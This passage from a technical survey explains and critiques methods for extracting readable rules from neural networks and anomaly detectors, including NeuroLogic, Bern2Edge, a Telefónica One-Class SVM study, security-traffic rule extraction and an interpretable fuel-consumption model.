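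The highest-scoring units become yes-or-no signals. Each "stop" reading produces a pattern of signals, such as yes, yes, no. The list of all these patterns is a first rule for stopping, but it is too long, so a decision tree condenses it. The last step expresses each signal in terms of the inputs, for example by training another tree to predict from the sensor readings when the signal is on. This approach uses the network's internals to choose which signals to explain, and a pedagogical method to explain them.

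Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE and with CGXplain, a 2023 method that uses linear programming to keep the rule set small. They used the same data and network designs as the ECLAIRE tests.

| Data | NeuroLogic: accuracy | NeuroLogic: fidelity | NeuroLogic: rules | NeuroLogic: time | CGXplain: fidelity | CGXplain: rules | CGXplain: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 89.6% | 90.3% | 10.8 | 1 s | 92.4% | 3.6 | 9 s |
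| Tumour receptors | 92.8% | 92.7% | 5.8 | 6 s | 94.7% | 5.9 | 463 s |
| Tumour tissue type | 90.7% | 92.0% | 3.6 | 2 s | 89.1% | 5.2 | 285 s |
| Telescope | 84.6% | 90.8% | 6.0 | 17 s | 91.5% | 7.4 | 45 s |

NeuroLogic was faster than ECLAIRE and CGXplain on all four data sets. ECLAIRE needed 240 seconds for the telescope data on the same machine. CGXplain's rules were more faithful to the network than NeuroLogic's on three of the four data sets, and both methods produced rule sets short enough to fit on an index card.

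Geng and colleagues also credit NeuroLogic with far shorter rules than ECLAIRE, but the comparison is faulty because it sets a total against an average. They give the average length of ECLAIRE's rules on the telescope data as 1,513 conditions, which is the length of the whole rule set (396 rules with an average of 3.82 conditions each). NeuroLogic's figure of 3.6 must be an average per rule, because its six rules could hardly have only 3.6 conditions in total. A person may also have to read more than NeuroLogic's count suggests, since a condition about a hidden unit makes sense only together with the tree that translates it.

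The larger network was DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, which is small by current standards but hundreds of times larger than any of the others. It classifies Twitter posts as anger, joy, optimism or sadness, and gets 80.59% of them right. NeuroLogic's 114 rules for the last of DistilBERT's six layers, which have four to six conditions each, got 80.58% right. Rules for the first layer got only 39% right.

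The match is less impressive than it looks. Geng and colleagues compare accuracy here instead of fidelity, and two classifiers that are each right about 80.6% of the time could agree on as few as 61% of the posts. The rules also concern hidden units, and those in the last layer are one step from the output, so it is unsurprising that the answer can be predicted from them.

To find out what the units respond to, the researchers hid one word at a time and checked whether a rule stopped applying. For sadness, the words that mattered in the last layer included "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare", while in the first layers they were mostly words like "the" and "of". A classifier based on these words and their positions had an F1 score of 0.499 for sadness (1 is perfect), compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. This classifier can be read by a person, but it captures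 far less than the rules about hidden units.

### Fidelity and the number of rules

The telescope results show that a rule set can be long because of the extraction method. DeepRED's 5,143 rules were less faithful than ECLAIRE's 396, which were less faithful than CGXplain's seven or so. Within a single method, shortening the rules usually lowers fidelity. When Zilke and colleagues removed more of the inputs before running DeepRED, the rules became shorter in most experiments, but fidelity fell sharply on the handwritten digits, though it improved on one synthetic data set. Training ECLAIRE on half of the cases cut the running time and the number of rules by about half and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point.

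Some networks have no short description. For example, the odd-or-even function needs 1,024 conditions whatever the method. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searched for m-of-n rules, the kind Trepan uses, that describe individual layers of deep image networks with the best compromise between length and error. For the inner layers, it often found no rules that were both simple and accurate enough. A few rules may therefore summarize a deep network's decisions well even when no readable set of rules describes how the network reaches them.

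### Keeping the hidden units in the rules

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, avoid the explosion by never merging the layers. Their system writes a logic program, a set of rules from which a solver works out what follows. A rule may contain "not", which holds if nothing in the program establishes the fact in question. They demonstrate it on a network with six hidden units that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The resulting program has six rules and mentions only two of the units, here called P and Q:

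- IF P is low THEN the output is 0.
- IF NOT P is low THEN the output is 1.
- IF Q is at most 0.22 THEN P is low.
- IF Q is above 0.75 THEN P is low.
- IF both inputs are 0 THEN Q is at most 0.22.
- IF both inputs are 1 THEN Q is above 0.75.

Following the chain upwards gives 0 for equal inputs and 1 for unequal ones. The program grows only in proportion to the network, but a reader has to work through units like P and Q that have no meaning outside the network. Trieu and Son concede that a large program would be hard to inspect by eye, and see it as something for software to use in ranking inputs or generating explanations.

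They tested the system on two synthetic data sets. On the XOR data from the ECLAIRE tests, the programs were 92.6% to 94.0% accurate and the networks, which had only one hidden layer, 95.1% to 96.3%. On a harder version, in which three inputs matter, the programs reached 80.7% to 83.4% and the networks 90.3% to 92.3%. The paper's "fidelity" compares these accuracies, so it does not measure how often the programs and networks agree.

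The programs were more useful for simplifying a network. Trieu and Son counted how often each hidden unit occurred in the rules and found that only a few mattered. They reduced one network from 128 hidden units to 10, and its accuracy stayed at about 92%.

### Running the rules instead of the network

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs extracted rules on small devices with little memory and power, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. A small network is first trained to imitate a large one. Each of its units applies an adjustable curve, a Bernstein polynomial, to the weighted sum of its inputs, and the curve's turning points help to divide the possible sums into intervals. Each condition in a rule requires a unit's sum to fall in a certain interval. The program combines up to three conditions and keeps a rule if at least 85% of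 the cases it covers get the same output. From these rules it selects a small set that covers as many cases as possible. If two rules disagree about a case, the program uses the one that did better on the training data. If no rule covers a case, it uses a small decision tree.

One test used census data on 48,842 people to predict their income group. The 29 rules, averaging 1.7 conditions each, covered 84.0% of the test cases, and the tree handled the rest. Together they got 83.1% of all cases right, compared with 84.3% for the network the rules came from. On the chip, the rules used 30 multiplier circuits and took 151 clock cycles, while a compressed version of the large original network used 273 circuits and took 40,305 cycles. Most of this speed-up comes from shrinking the network. A small network running directly on the chip, with its curves stored as tables, took 70 cycles and was 84.6%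 accurate, but it needed 69 multiplier circuits. Rules make sense here mainly if multipliers are scarce or somebody wants to inspect the logic.

The rules take some effort to inspect. In the census test, each condition uses a weighted sum of up to seven inputs, something like "0.6 × age + 0.3 × weekly hours − 0.2 × years of schooling is between 1.1 and 1.9". An auditor can recalculate this exactly for any person but will struggle to judge whether it is sensible. However, the rules are the logic that actually runs, so only their accuracy matters, not their fidelity to a network.

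A drop in rule coverage can also warn that conditions have changed. Gamal El-Din and colleagues extracted rules from 2018 data from California and applied them to Mississippi, Wyoming and West Virginia. The share of people covered by a rule fell from 90.1% to 85.8%, and accuracy on those people fell from 80.3% to 76.4%. An operator can monitor coverage without the correct answers, which often arrive much later or never.

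### Proving that a rule always holds

DeepRED, ECLAIRE and NeuroLogic all learn their rules from a sample of cases, so the rules do not guarantee how the network will behave if a company keeps using it. Suppose an engineer extracts the rule IF suction pressure is below 0.75 bar THEN stop, and it matches the network on all 1,000 test readings with low suction pressure. The engineer can then be 95% confident that the rule and the network disagree on no more than about 0.3% of readings of the same kind. The test gives no such assurance about other kinds of readings, such as those from a broken sensor.

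Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking whether a network of ReLU units obeys a rule for every possible input is co-NP-complete. ReLU units, a very common type, output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Given an input that breaks a rule, one can quickly show that the rule is false. But nobody knows a method that confirms every true rule in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The result covers rules with simple thresholds, rules about weighted sums like those of Bern2Edge, and m-of-n rules.

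The proof turns a notoriously hard kind of puzzle into a rule check. The puzzle is to decide whether some switches can be set to meet every requirement on a list. A requirement might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". Wurm builds a network with one unit for each requirement, which reaches 1 only if the requirement is met. With three requirements, the output is the sum of the three units minus 2, or 0 if that is negative, so it reaches 1 only if all three are met. The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

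This is a worst-case result, and many particular checks are feasible. Once we know which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs, and a computer can easily check a rule against that. But 20 units have about a million possible on-off patterns, and 300 units have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking every pattern is therefore feasible only for small networks. Verification programs can handle larger ones by ruling out many patterns at once, which is how researchers proved properties of one aircraft network.

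Restricting the rule to a small region of inputs also helps, because most units then cannot switch. Gamal El-Din and colleagues checked whether small measurement errors could change a decision on the telescope data. They calculated the lowest and highest values each sum could take and tested whether any of them would alter the output. This method never certifies an unstable decision, but it may fail to certify a stable one. With errors of up to 5% of each input's standard deviation, it certified 42.7% of the rules' decisions but only 16.0% of those made by the network behind them. Rules are easier to check because their conditions depend directly on the inputs, with no layers in between.

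Engineers may also want to know whether a whole set of rules makes sense. Wurm calls a set consistent if some network could obey all of its rules, and exhaustive if the rules determine the output for every input. For every kind of rule listed so far, checking either property is at least as hard as the puzzles above. A set is guaranteed to be consistent if the conditions of different rules are separated by a gap and each rule allows at least one output. The rules "IF vibration is above 7 mm/s THEN stop" and "IF vibration is below 5 mm/s THEN run" meet this requirement, but they are not exhaustive because neither covers a pump at 6 mm/s.

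Checking whether a given network obeys a monotonicity rule, such as "more vibration never lowers the alarm score", is as hard as checking the earlier rules, even though monotonicity rules look easier. They are always consistent with one another, because a network with a constant output obeys all of them. For the same reason, they never determine the output.

Wurm also proved that no finite set of threshold, weighted-sum or m-of-n rules can determine the numerical output of a ReLU network, unless that output is constant. If KSB's pump network uses ReLU units, for example, rules can keep its output within limits but cannot reproduce it exactly. Rules about weighted sums could in principle list every input region that triggers the alarm, since a ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. For a deep network, that list may be far too long to write down. An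 engineer who needs certainty that the pump stops below 0.75 bar can get it more easily by writing that rule into the controller and letting it override the network.

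## Explaining an anomaly detector at Telefónica with extracted rules

Companies also use black-box models other than neural networks, such as the One-Class SVM (support vector machine), which searches unlabelled data for anomalies, meaning cases that differ from most of the others. In *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019) reviewed methods for extracting rules from One-Class SVMs and compared them on public data and on data from the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, where two of them worked. Most of the methods are pedagogical, so they would also work on a neural network or any other detector that labels cases as normal or anomalous. The final version appeared in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2022.

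Unlike the banks, which eventually learn who repaid, Telefónica had no record of which hours at its call centre, or which days of a vehicle's use, were truly anomalous. So nobody could measure how often the detector or the rules were right, only how well they matched each other.

### How a One-Class SVM finds anomalies

A One-Class SVM draws a frontier around the region where cases lie close together and classifies everything outside it as anomalous. To place the frontier, it selects some of the training cases, called support vectors, and gives each one a weight. It then scores any case like this:

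score = (weight 1 × similarity to support vector 1) + (weight 2 × similarity to support vector 2) + … − threshold

A case with a positive score is normal. The study used two formulas for similarity, called the RBF and linear kernels. The RBF kernel sets the similarity to e^(−γ × squared distance), where γ is a number that the user chooses. With the study's γ of 0.1, two identical cases have a similarity of 1, two cases that are 2 units apart have 0.67, and two that are 5 units apart have 0.08. For example, with two support vectors weighted 0.5 each and a threshold of 0.6, a case 1 unit from one vector and 2 units from the other scores about 0.19, so it is normal. A case 5 units from one and 6 units from the other scores about −0.55, so it is an anomaly. The RBF kernel produces rounded frontiers, while the linear kernel produces a flat one.

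The user also chooses a parameter ν, which was 0.1 in the study. At most a fraction ν of the training cases can fall outside the frontier, and at least that fraction become support vectors. One of Telefónica's data sets has 59,844 rows, so the detector's score for a single row is a sum of at least 5,984 terms, one per support vector. Although the formula is simple, a person can't tell from thousands of terms why a particular row is anomalous.

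### Drawing boxes around the normal cases

Núñez, Angulo and Català proposed a way to extract rules from ordinary SVMs in 2002, and Barbado and colleagues adapted it to anomaly detection. It works like this:

1. Train the detector on all the data and let it sort the cases into normal and anomalous ones.
2. Group the normal cases into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts neighbouring cases together.
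3. Draw a box around each cluster. The cases farthest from the centre determine the lowest and highest value of each input.
4. Check whether any anomalies lie inside a box. If they do, use more clusters, which makes the boxes smaller.
5. Turn each box without anomalies into a rule, and delete every rule whose box lies entirely inside another one.

K-means works only on numbers, so for categorical inputs, such as the make of a car, the method runs steps 2 to 4 separately for each combination of categories that occurs among the normal cases.

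Suppose a detector has classified seven readings from a pump that runs at either low or full speed:

| Reading | Vibration (mm/s) | Temperature (°C) | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 41 | normal |
| 2 | 2.6 | 48 | normal |
| 3 | 3.0 | 45 | normal |
| 4 | 5.0 | 62 | normal |
| 5 | 5.4 | 70 | normal |
| 6 | 6.0 | 65 | normal |
| 7 | 5.5 | 46 | anomaly |

A single box around all the normal readings runs from 2.0 to 6.0 mm/s and from 41 to 70 °C, and reading 7 lies inside it. With two clusters, the boxes separate the low-speed readings from the full-speed ones, and reading 7 lies in neither. The two boxes give two rules:

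- IF vibration is between 2.0 and 3.0 AND temperature is between 41 and 48 THEN normal.
- IF vibration is between 5.0 and 6.0 AND temperature is between 62 and 70 THEN normal.

These rules also show what would make reading 7 normal. It would satisfy the low-speed rule if its vibration fell from 5.5 to 3.0 mm/s or less, and the full-speed rule if its temperature rose from 46 to at least 62 °C. An explanation that names the change that would reverse the output is called counterfactual. The low-speed rule points a mechanic to the excess vibration, because a cool, slow pump should not shake like a fast one. Meeting the full-speed rule would mean heating the pump, which would be the wrong response. The rules only describe which readings the detector accepts, so an engineer still has to decide which change makes sense.

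Barbado and colleagues wanted all such advice to be reliable, so they kept only rules with a precision of 1, which they call P@1 rules. In the data at hand, a P@1 rule covers cases of only one class. A box with 999 normal cases and one anomaly has a precision of 99.9%, so it doesn't qualify. As a result, some cases have no rule. The team extracted rules for the anomalies in the same way, by drawing boxes around them, because those rules give a general picture of what anomalies look like.

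The study compared three ways of shrinking the boxes. Suppose the pump data also include an anomaly in the middle of the full-speed box but none in the low-speed box.

- "Keep_reset", the method from 2002, turns the low-speed box into a rule and removes its readings. It then starts again with a single cluster for the remaining readings and adds clusters until another box is free of anomalies.
- "Split" also accepts the low-speed box. It divides the full-speed cluster in two, and divides each half again if its box still contains an anomaly.
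- "Keep" clusters all the readings again, first into three groups, then into four, until no box contains an anomaly. Barbado and colleagues reasoned that some patterns show up only when all the cases are present. The drawback is that "keep" may cut up the low-speed readings for no reason.

### The other methods in the comparison

Barbado and colleagues compared the boxes with six existing methods:

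- A surrogate tree learns from the detector's outputs, as Trepan does, but only on the existing cases.
- Anchors finds a rule for one case at a time. It starts with rules that have a single condition and extends the best ones. To test a rule, it generates similar cases that satisfy the rule and checks whether the detector gives them the same label. Among the rules that are precise enough, it picks the one with the highest coverage.
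- RuleFit turns the paths of decision trees into rules and uses them, together with the original inputs, in a linear model. Each rule gets a weight that shows how much it contributes.
- SkopeRules also takes its rules from many trees, but it discards those with low precision or recall (the share of the relevant cases that a rule finds) and then removes near-duplicates.
- A falling rule list is a sequence of rules in which the probability of the outcome declines from one rule to the next, much as a hospital sees its most urgent patients first.
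- Boolean rules by column generation produce an unordered list, and a case belongs to the class if it satisfies any rule on it. The study used a faster, approximate version.

Anchors explains one case at a time, so Barbado and colleagues ran it on every case, or on up to 1,000 representative cases when the data set was large. They then deleted rules contained within other rules. The remaining rules describe the whole detector.

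### Four measures of quality

Without correct labels, the study could not use accuracy. Barbado and colleagues also saw no need for fidelity, on the grounds that P@1 rules always match the detector on the cases they cover. They measured four other qualities, some of them with two figures:

- Comprehensibility: the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.
- Representativeness: the share of cases that at least one P@1 rule covers, counting only the class that the rules describe, plus the share that a typical single rule covers.
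- Stability: the share of artificial cases on which the rules and the detector agree. An algorithm picks representative real cases, and the program generates random cases close to them.
- Diversity: how little the rules overlap. For two boxes, the program looks at two inputs at a time and divides the area that the boxes share by the total area that they cover. It subtracts the result from 1 and averages over all the comparisons.

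For example, if one box covers vibrations from 2 to 4 mm/s and another covers 3 to 5 mm/s, both at 40 to 50 °C, the shared area is 10 and the area they cover together is 30. The diversity is 1 − 10/30, or about 0.67.

A combined score adds up all the figures, with more points for fewer and shorter rules. Barbado and colleagues call it very naive. It penalizes extra rules only lightly, because it divides the number of rules by the number of cases in the class. In Telefónica's vehicle data, which has about 54,000 normal rows, a set of 1,000 rules would lose less than 0.02 of a point.

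### The data and the tests

The study used six data sets, and nobody had labelled the anomalies in Telefónica's own two.

| Data | Rows | Numeric inputs | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic activity, small version | 669 | 2 | 0 |
| Seismic activity, full version | 1,705 | 7 | 2 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 42,000 | 7 | 4 |
| Telefónica call centre | 2,712 | 5 | 0 |
| Telefónica vehicles | 59,844 | 49 | 12 |
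| US census of 1990 | 106,819 | 7 | 2 |

The call-centre data record the number of calls in each hour. Barbado and colleagues represented times as positions on a circle, so that 23:00 is close to midnight, and converted them back to ordinary times in the finished rules. Telefónica also studied excess fuel use in vehicle fleets. Each row of the vehicle data describes one vehicle on one day, with inputs such as the highest coolant temperature and the number of times the engine ran at high speed.

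With two kernels, and rules for either normal cases or anomalies, there were up to 24 combinations for comparing two methods. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows whether a difference could be due to chance. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same method.

### A rejected hypothesis

With the RBF kernel, the "keep" method needed an average of 154 rules for normal cases and about 67 for anomalies. With the linear kernel, it needed 67 for normal cases. The p-value was 0.03 for both differences, the lowest the test can give with six data sets, so "keep" must have needed more rules for normal cases with the RBF kernel on every data set. "Split" needed 396 rules with the RBF kernel and 221 with the linear one, but the evidence for that difference is weak, with a p-value of 0.09. The other methods showed no clear difference. Barbado and colleagues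 had expected normal cases to need the fewest rules with the RBF kernel, because its frontier wraps around them and a few boxes should be enough to enclose them.

A likely reason is that a rounded region fits badly into a box. An anomaly can lie outside the frontier but still inside a corner of the box, and each one forces the method to draw smaller boxes. The number of rules rose sharply for several methods on the cardiovascular and vehicle data. These datasets have the most inputs, and a box has more corners when there are more inputs.

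### Comparing the three variants

The second hypothesis was that the new variants, "keep" and "split", would do about as well as "keep_reset". Barbado and colleagues consider it partly confirmed. They also tried each variant with k-prototypes, a clustering algorithm that handles numbers and categories together. These are the averages for the data sets that contain categories:

| Clustering | Variant | Rules | Cases covered |
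|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | split | 407 | 75% |
| K-means | keep_reset | 260 | 69% |
| K-means | keep | 122 | 48% |
| K-prototypes | split | 214 | 58% |
| K-prototypes | keep_reset | 5 | 18% |
| K-prototypes | keep | 10 | 28% |

K-means covered more cases than k-prototypes but needed many more rules, partly because it produces separate rules for each combination of categories. Across all six data sets, "split" with k-means covered 83% of cases, "keep_reset" 76% and "keep" 54%. Stability did not clearly differ. "Keep" had the best combined score, 0.61 against 0.54 for "split", although it left nearly half of cases without a rule.

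If "keep" always continued until no box contained an anomaly, it should leave few normal cases uncovered. The published pseudocode may explain why it leaves more. The stopping test uses the last box checked, so the program can stop while other boxes still contain anomalies, and those boxes yield no rules.

### Comparing boxes with the other methods

The third hypothesis was that the boxes would give better explanations than the other methods. The table compares "split" with k-means to the rest. A dash means the difference from "split" could be due to chance.

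| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Cases covered | Stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes ("split") | 286.6 | 29.0 | 83% | 58% | 0.54 |
| Surrogate tree | 7.7 | 5.7 | 28% | – | – |
| RuleFit | 21.4 | 3.3 | 45% | – | 0.27 |
| SkopeRules | 2.8 | 1.7 | 22% | – | 0.33 |
| Anchors | 20.4 | 3.4 | 14% | 35% | 0.26 |
| Falling rule list | 2.2 | 2.2 | 12% | 26% | 0.21 |
| Boolean rules | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2% | 4% | 0.04 |

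Barbado and colleagues conclude that the boxes are better in representativeness, stability and diversity, and worse in comprehensibility. The evidence is strong for representativeness. For stability, "split" clearly beat only three of the six methods. For diversity, it clearly beat only the surrogate tree, and the Boolean rules scored slightly higher than "split". The diversity measure is flawed here because the Boolean method found only 0.2 P@1 rules on average, so it usually had no rules that could overlap.

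Requiring perfect precision also favours the box methods. They keep shrinking their boxes until no anomalies remain inside, whereas Anchors accepts any rule above a chosen precision, and the comparison then ignores its rules with precision below 1. Barbado and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if they had counted all the rules. The surrogate tree's figures are puzzling for another reason. The study used the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, with which a tree normally keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one class. Its leaves should then give P@1 rules for almost every case, not just 28%.

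Anchors has done poorly elsewhere too. Crupi, Regoli and colleagues (2024) developed DTOR to explain anomalies to internal auditors at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They tested Anchors on 100,000 rows of the bank's data with an isolation forest, a detector that looks for cases that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. Anchors produced a rule that applied to the case being explained for only 6% of the test cases. DTOR trains a decision tree to predict the anomaly score, giving extra weight to the case being explained. It then reports the path that case takes through the tree, so the rule always applies to the case.

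With a One-Class SVM, DTOR and Anchors always found a rule on the bank's data. DTOR's rules had eight conditions, 68% precision and 30% coverage, while Anchors' rules had one condition, 55% precision and 80% coverage. The detector flagged about half of all cases at the settings used, so 55% precision is hardly better than having no rule. These figures were measured partly on artificial cases, which is a harder test than measuring precision on the training data.

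### How long the rules are

The rules have 29 conditions on average, but the number varies widely between data sets. A box needs a lower and an upper limit for every numeric input and one condition for every category. A rule for the small seismic data set has 4 conditions, while a rule for Telefónica's vehicles has 2 × 49 + 12 = 110. Each rule includes every input, so it doesn't show which ones matter.

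For a single anomaly, this is less of a problem. A program can find the box closest to the case and show only the limits the case breaks. A fleet manager would then see two or three lines, such as a coolant temperature above the normal range for that model. But someone who has to approve the detector as a whole needs to read all 287 rules, which have 29 conditions each, or more than 8,000 in total. Barbado and colleagues note that a person can get lost in an explanation with hundreds of steps.

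### Precision 1 on new cases

A P@1 rule has perfect precision only on the data used to draw its boxes. Suppose the detector's normal region is a circle and the box fits tightly around it. The four corners, which make up 21% of the box, lie outside the circle, so the detector would flag any case there even though the rule classifies it as normal. With ten inputs instead of two, the region is a ten-dimensional ball that fills only about 0.25% of its box. The rule still has a precision of 1 as long as no case in the data lies in a corner.

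Counterfactual advice can move a case into one of these corners. If a vehicle exceeds the limits on five inputs, the smallest change that satisfies the rule brings all five exactly to their limits, where the detector may still report an anomaly. A program can easily catch this by running the changed case through the detector before showing the advice, and discarding the advice if the detector still flags the case.

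The stability figures confirm that the match is much weaker away from the training data. "Split" agreed with the detector on 58% of the artificial cases, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The disagreements are of two kinds. The less serious kind is a gap in the rules. In the pump example, no rule covers a new reading of 5.4 mm/s and 71 °C because it is one degree outside the full-speed box, although the detector would probably accept it. Such gaps do not violate P@1. The more serious kind, which does violate it, is a rule that calls a case normal when the detector flags it. The study does not report how often this happened.

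Uncovered cases matter if a company wants to run the rules in place of the detector. Suppose the detector flags 10% of cases, the rules cover 83% of the normal ones, and the company treats every uncovered case as an anomaly. The rules would then flag all the detector's anomalies plus 17% of the remaining 90%, or about 25% of all cases. The detector would not have flagged about three in five of these. Fidelity would be about 85%.

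### Security data without anomalies

Step 4 of the method uses anomalies to find boxes that are too large. Li, Li and colleagues pointed out in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (2023) that a company may not have any. Security teams often train detectors on normal network traffic alone, because attacks are rare and take many forms. A good detector then flags almost nothing in the training data. The first box, drawn around all the traffic, contains no anomalies, so the method stops with a single huge rule. Barbado and colleagues avoided this problem by setting ν to 0.1, which lets the detector flag up to a tenth of its training data.

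The method of Li and colleagues doesn't need anomalies because it queries the detector about cases that it makes up. It has two stages.

In the first stage, a decision tree divides the normal cases into groups. It chooses its questions to separate cases with different detector scores, rather than known classes as an ordinary tree would. The normal cases are grouped because web, email and database services each produce their own pattern of traffic, and one box around all of them would include a lot of empty space.

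In the second stage, the method draws a box around each group and pushes its sides outwards. Suppose one group of pump readings has vibrations between 2.0 and 3.0 mm/s. The method generates points just beyond 3.0, runs the detector on them, and continues from the points that score as least normal. If it first finds an anomaly at 3.9, it sets the limit to 3.9. If the score hardly changes however far it moves, it drops the limit, which makes the rule shorter. The finished rules describe normal traffic, and any connection that no rule covers counts as an attack.

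Li and colleagues tested the method on three public collections of network traffic with 30 or 80 inputs per connection, such as the average packet size. For comparison, they implemented the Telefónica method themselves. These are the results for a One-Class SVM:

| Data | Boxes: fidelity | Boxes: attacks detected | Li and colleagues: fidelity | Li and colleagues: attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
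| CIC-IDS2017 | 7.3% | 0% | 92.8% | 100% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 60.5% | 30.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| TON-IoT | 4.9% | 0% | 95.1% | 100% |

On two of the collections, the boxes missed every attack, as expected when a method stops at a huge first box. A tree method that, like Trepan, uses the detector to label generated cases did much better on those two, with fidelities of 91.9% and 81.4%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 it reached only 51.1%, less than the boxes. Without the second stage, Li and colleagues' own method still had a fidelity of 96.5% on CIC-IDS2017 but only 6.5% on TON-IoT, so fidelity can depend heavily on the outward search.

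The low fidelity of the boxes partly reflects the test data. On CIC-IDS2017, rules that detected no attacks and raised no false alarms were right in 6.7% of cases, so about 93% of the test cases must have been attacks. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, the same rules would have a fidelity close to 100%, so the share of attacks detected is more informative than fidelity.

False alarms are the bigger worry in practice. The rules from Li and colleagues correctly classified 97.5% to 100% of normal connections when the detector was a One-Class SVM. They flagged the most normal connections, 17%, when the detector was a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On a network with a million normal connections a day, that would be about 173,000 false alarms.

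The extracted rules are fast enough to replace the detector, since checking one connection takes a few thousandths of a millisecond. It is unclear whether anyone could read the whole set, because Li and colleagues do not report how many rules they extracted or how long the rules were. They got the best results with trees up to 15 levels deep, which allows as many as 32,768 rules.

### Whether people can use the rules

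Li and colleagues show that their rules can explain single alarms. In a flooding attack, which overwhelms a server with traffic, the packets averaged 57 bytes, while the rule for normal traffic required more than 101. In a scan for open ports, the connection had a single packet, while the rule for normal traffic required more than 120 packets. Both explanations match what security experts know about these attacks. A mismatch would be just as useful, because if the rules identified flooding attacks by the sender's address, for example, an expert would suspect that all the attacks in the training data had come from the same computer.

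Li and colleagues wrote the expert interpretations themselves and concede that security practitioners may see things differently. They were working with Tencent's security department to include practitioners. Barbado and colleagues list the people who might need an explanation, from auditors to the people whom a model's outputs affect, but did not ask any of them either, so their study cannot show whether the rules would help a fleet manager find the right fault sooner.

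*PARs* (Feng, 2023), a paper from the manufacturer Siemens, asked 30 people who regularly work with anomaly detectors about several explanations of the same fault in a water tank. The inlet pump was running and the water level was above 10, but the outlet valve was closed. Anchors would give the rule "IF level is above 10 AND pump is on AND valve is closed THEN anomaly." Feng's format is "IF level is above 10 AND pump is on THEN the valve should be open," which identifies the faulty part and its proper state. Other formats only listed the suspicious inputs or gave each a weight.

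Of the 30 participants, 24 ranked Feng's format first, and its average rank was 1.4. Anchors came second with 2.3, and the formats without rules averaged between 3.8 and 5.3. The result suggests that people prefer rules, especially ones that state what should have happened. The boxes can also show this, since a broken limit indicates which values the detector classes as normal. But the participants saw only one example, and Feng told them to assume that all the explanations were accurate. When he used the rules to detect new anomalies in other data, those from Anchors had an average precision of only 55%, and his own had 67%.

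## Explaining excess fuel use in vehicle fleets with an interpretable model and business rules

The boxes extracted from Telefónica's One-Class SVM show which vehicle-days the detector accepts, but a fleet manager mainly wants to know what wasted the fuel and what to change. To address that question, *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Predicting and Explaining Vehicle Fuel Consumption Anomalies* (Barbado and Corcho, 2020) predicts fuel consumption with an interpretable model and passes the model's explanations through hand-written business rules before showing them to anyone. The journal version appeared in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in 2022.

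### Finding the unusual days

A device in each vehicle's diagnostics port sends readings such as engine speed, road speed and fuel used. A program condenses them into one row per vehicle per day, with up to 70 inputs that describe the vehicle (tyre pressure, oil temperature), the driving (harsh turns, idling) and the surroundings (rain, hours spent driving uphill). It discards days without fuel data and days with 5 km or less of driving, and fills other missing values with the median for the same make and model.

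Three rules then classify the day's route, with thresholds that domain experts checked:

- IF at most 50% of the driving time was in cities AND the distance was at least 30 km THEN highway.
- ELSE IF at least 65% of the driving time was in cities AND the distance was at most 30 km THEN city.
- ELSE combined.

The program compares each day only with days of the same make, model and route type. It flags a day if consumption, in litres per 100 km, exceeds this limit:

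limit = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Fuel use is below Q1 on a quarter of the days and below Q3 on three quarters of them. If Q1 is 6.0 litres and Q3 is 7.4 litres for a van's highway days, the limit is 7.4 + 1.5 × (7.4 − 6.0) = 9.5 litres. Before flagging anything, the program applies the same formula once to remove implausibly low or high values, which it treats as faulty data.

Anyone can compare two numbers, so the flag needs no further explanation. The model only has to find out what raised the consumption.

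### A model made of curves

The basic model is an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up one term per input:

predicted consumption = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that gives one input's contribution in litres per 100 km. Linear regression has the same form, but all its curves are straight lines. Statisticians call the general form a generalized additive model.

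Training improves the curves in tiny steps, cycling through the inputs one at a time. According to *InterpretML* (2019), which presents the software, this makes the order of the inputs irrelevant and reduces the problems caused by correlated inputs. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, but Barbado and Corcho left them out to keep the advice simple, so each prediction splits exactly into contributions from single inputs. They call the EBM a surrogate, but it learns from measured consumption rather than another model's outputs, so there is no black-box model for its explanations to misrepresent.

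The plain EBM has a single curve per input for the whole fleet, so it predicts that an extra speeding event adds as much fuel use for a small car as for a truck. For each make and model with at least 100 days of data, Barbado and Corcho's variant trains a second EBM to predict the first one's errors, then adds the two sets of curves together. If the fleet's curve attributes 0.3 litres to ten harsh brakes and the truck's correction adds 0.2, the explanation for the truck shows 0.5. Mixed fleets were also a problem in *Forecasting Auxiliary Energy Consumption for Electric Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2023), where explanations for a mixed population were misleading in the manner of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

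The second weakness is that a curve can fall where it should rise, for example making a ninth harsh brake appear to save fuel. CGA2M+, another additive model, lets the user require that a curve only rise or only fall.

### The business rules

Before an explanation reaches anyone, five rules correct it:

- Leave out categories such as the vehicle's make, because nobody can act on them.
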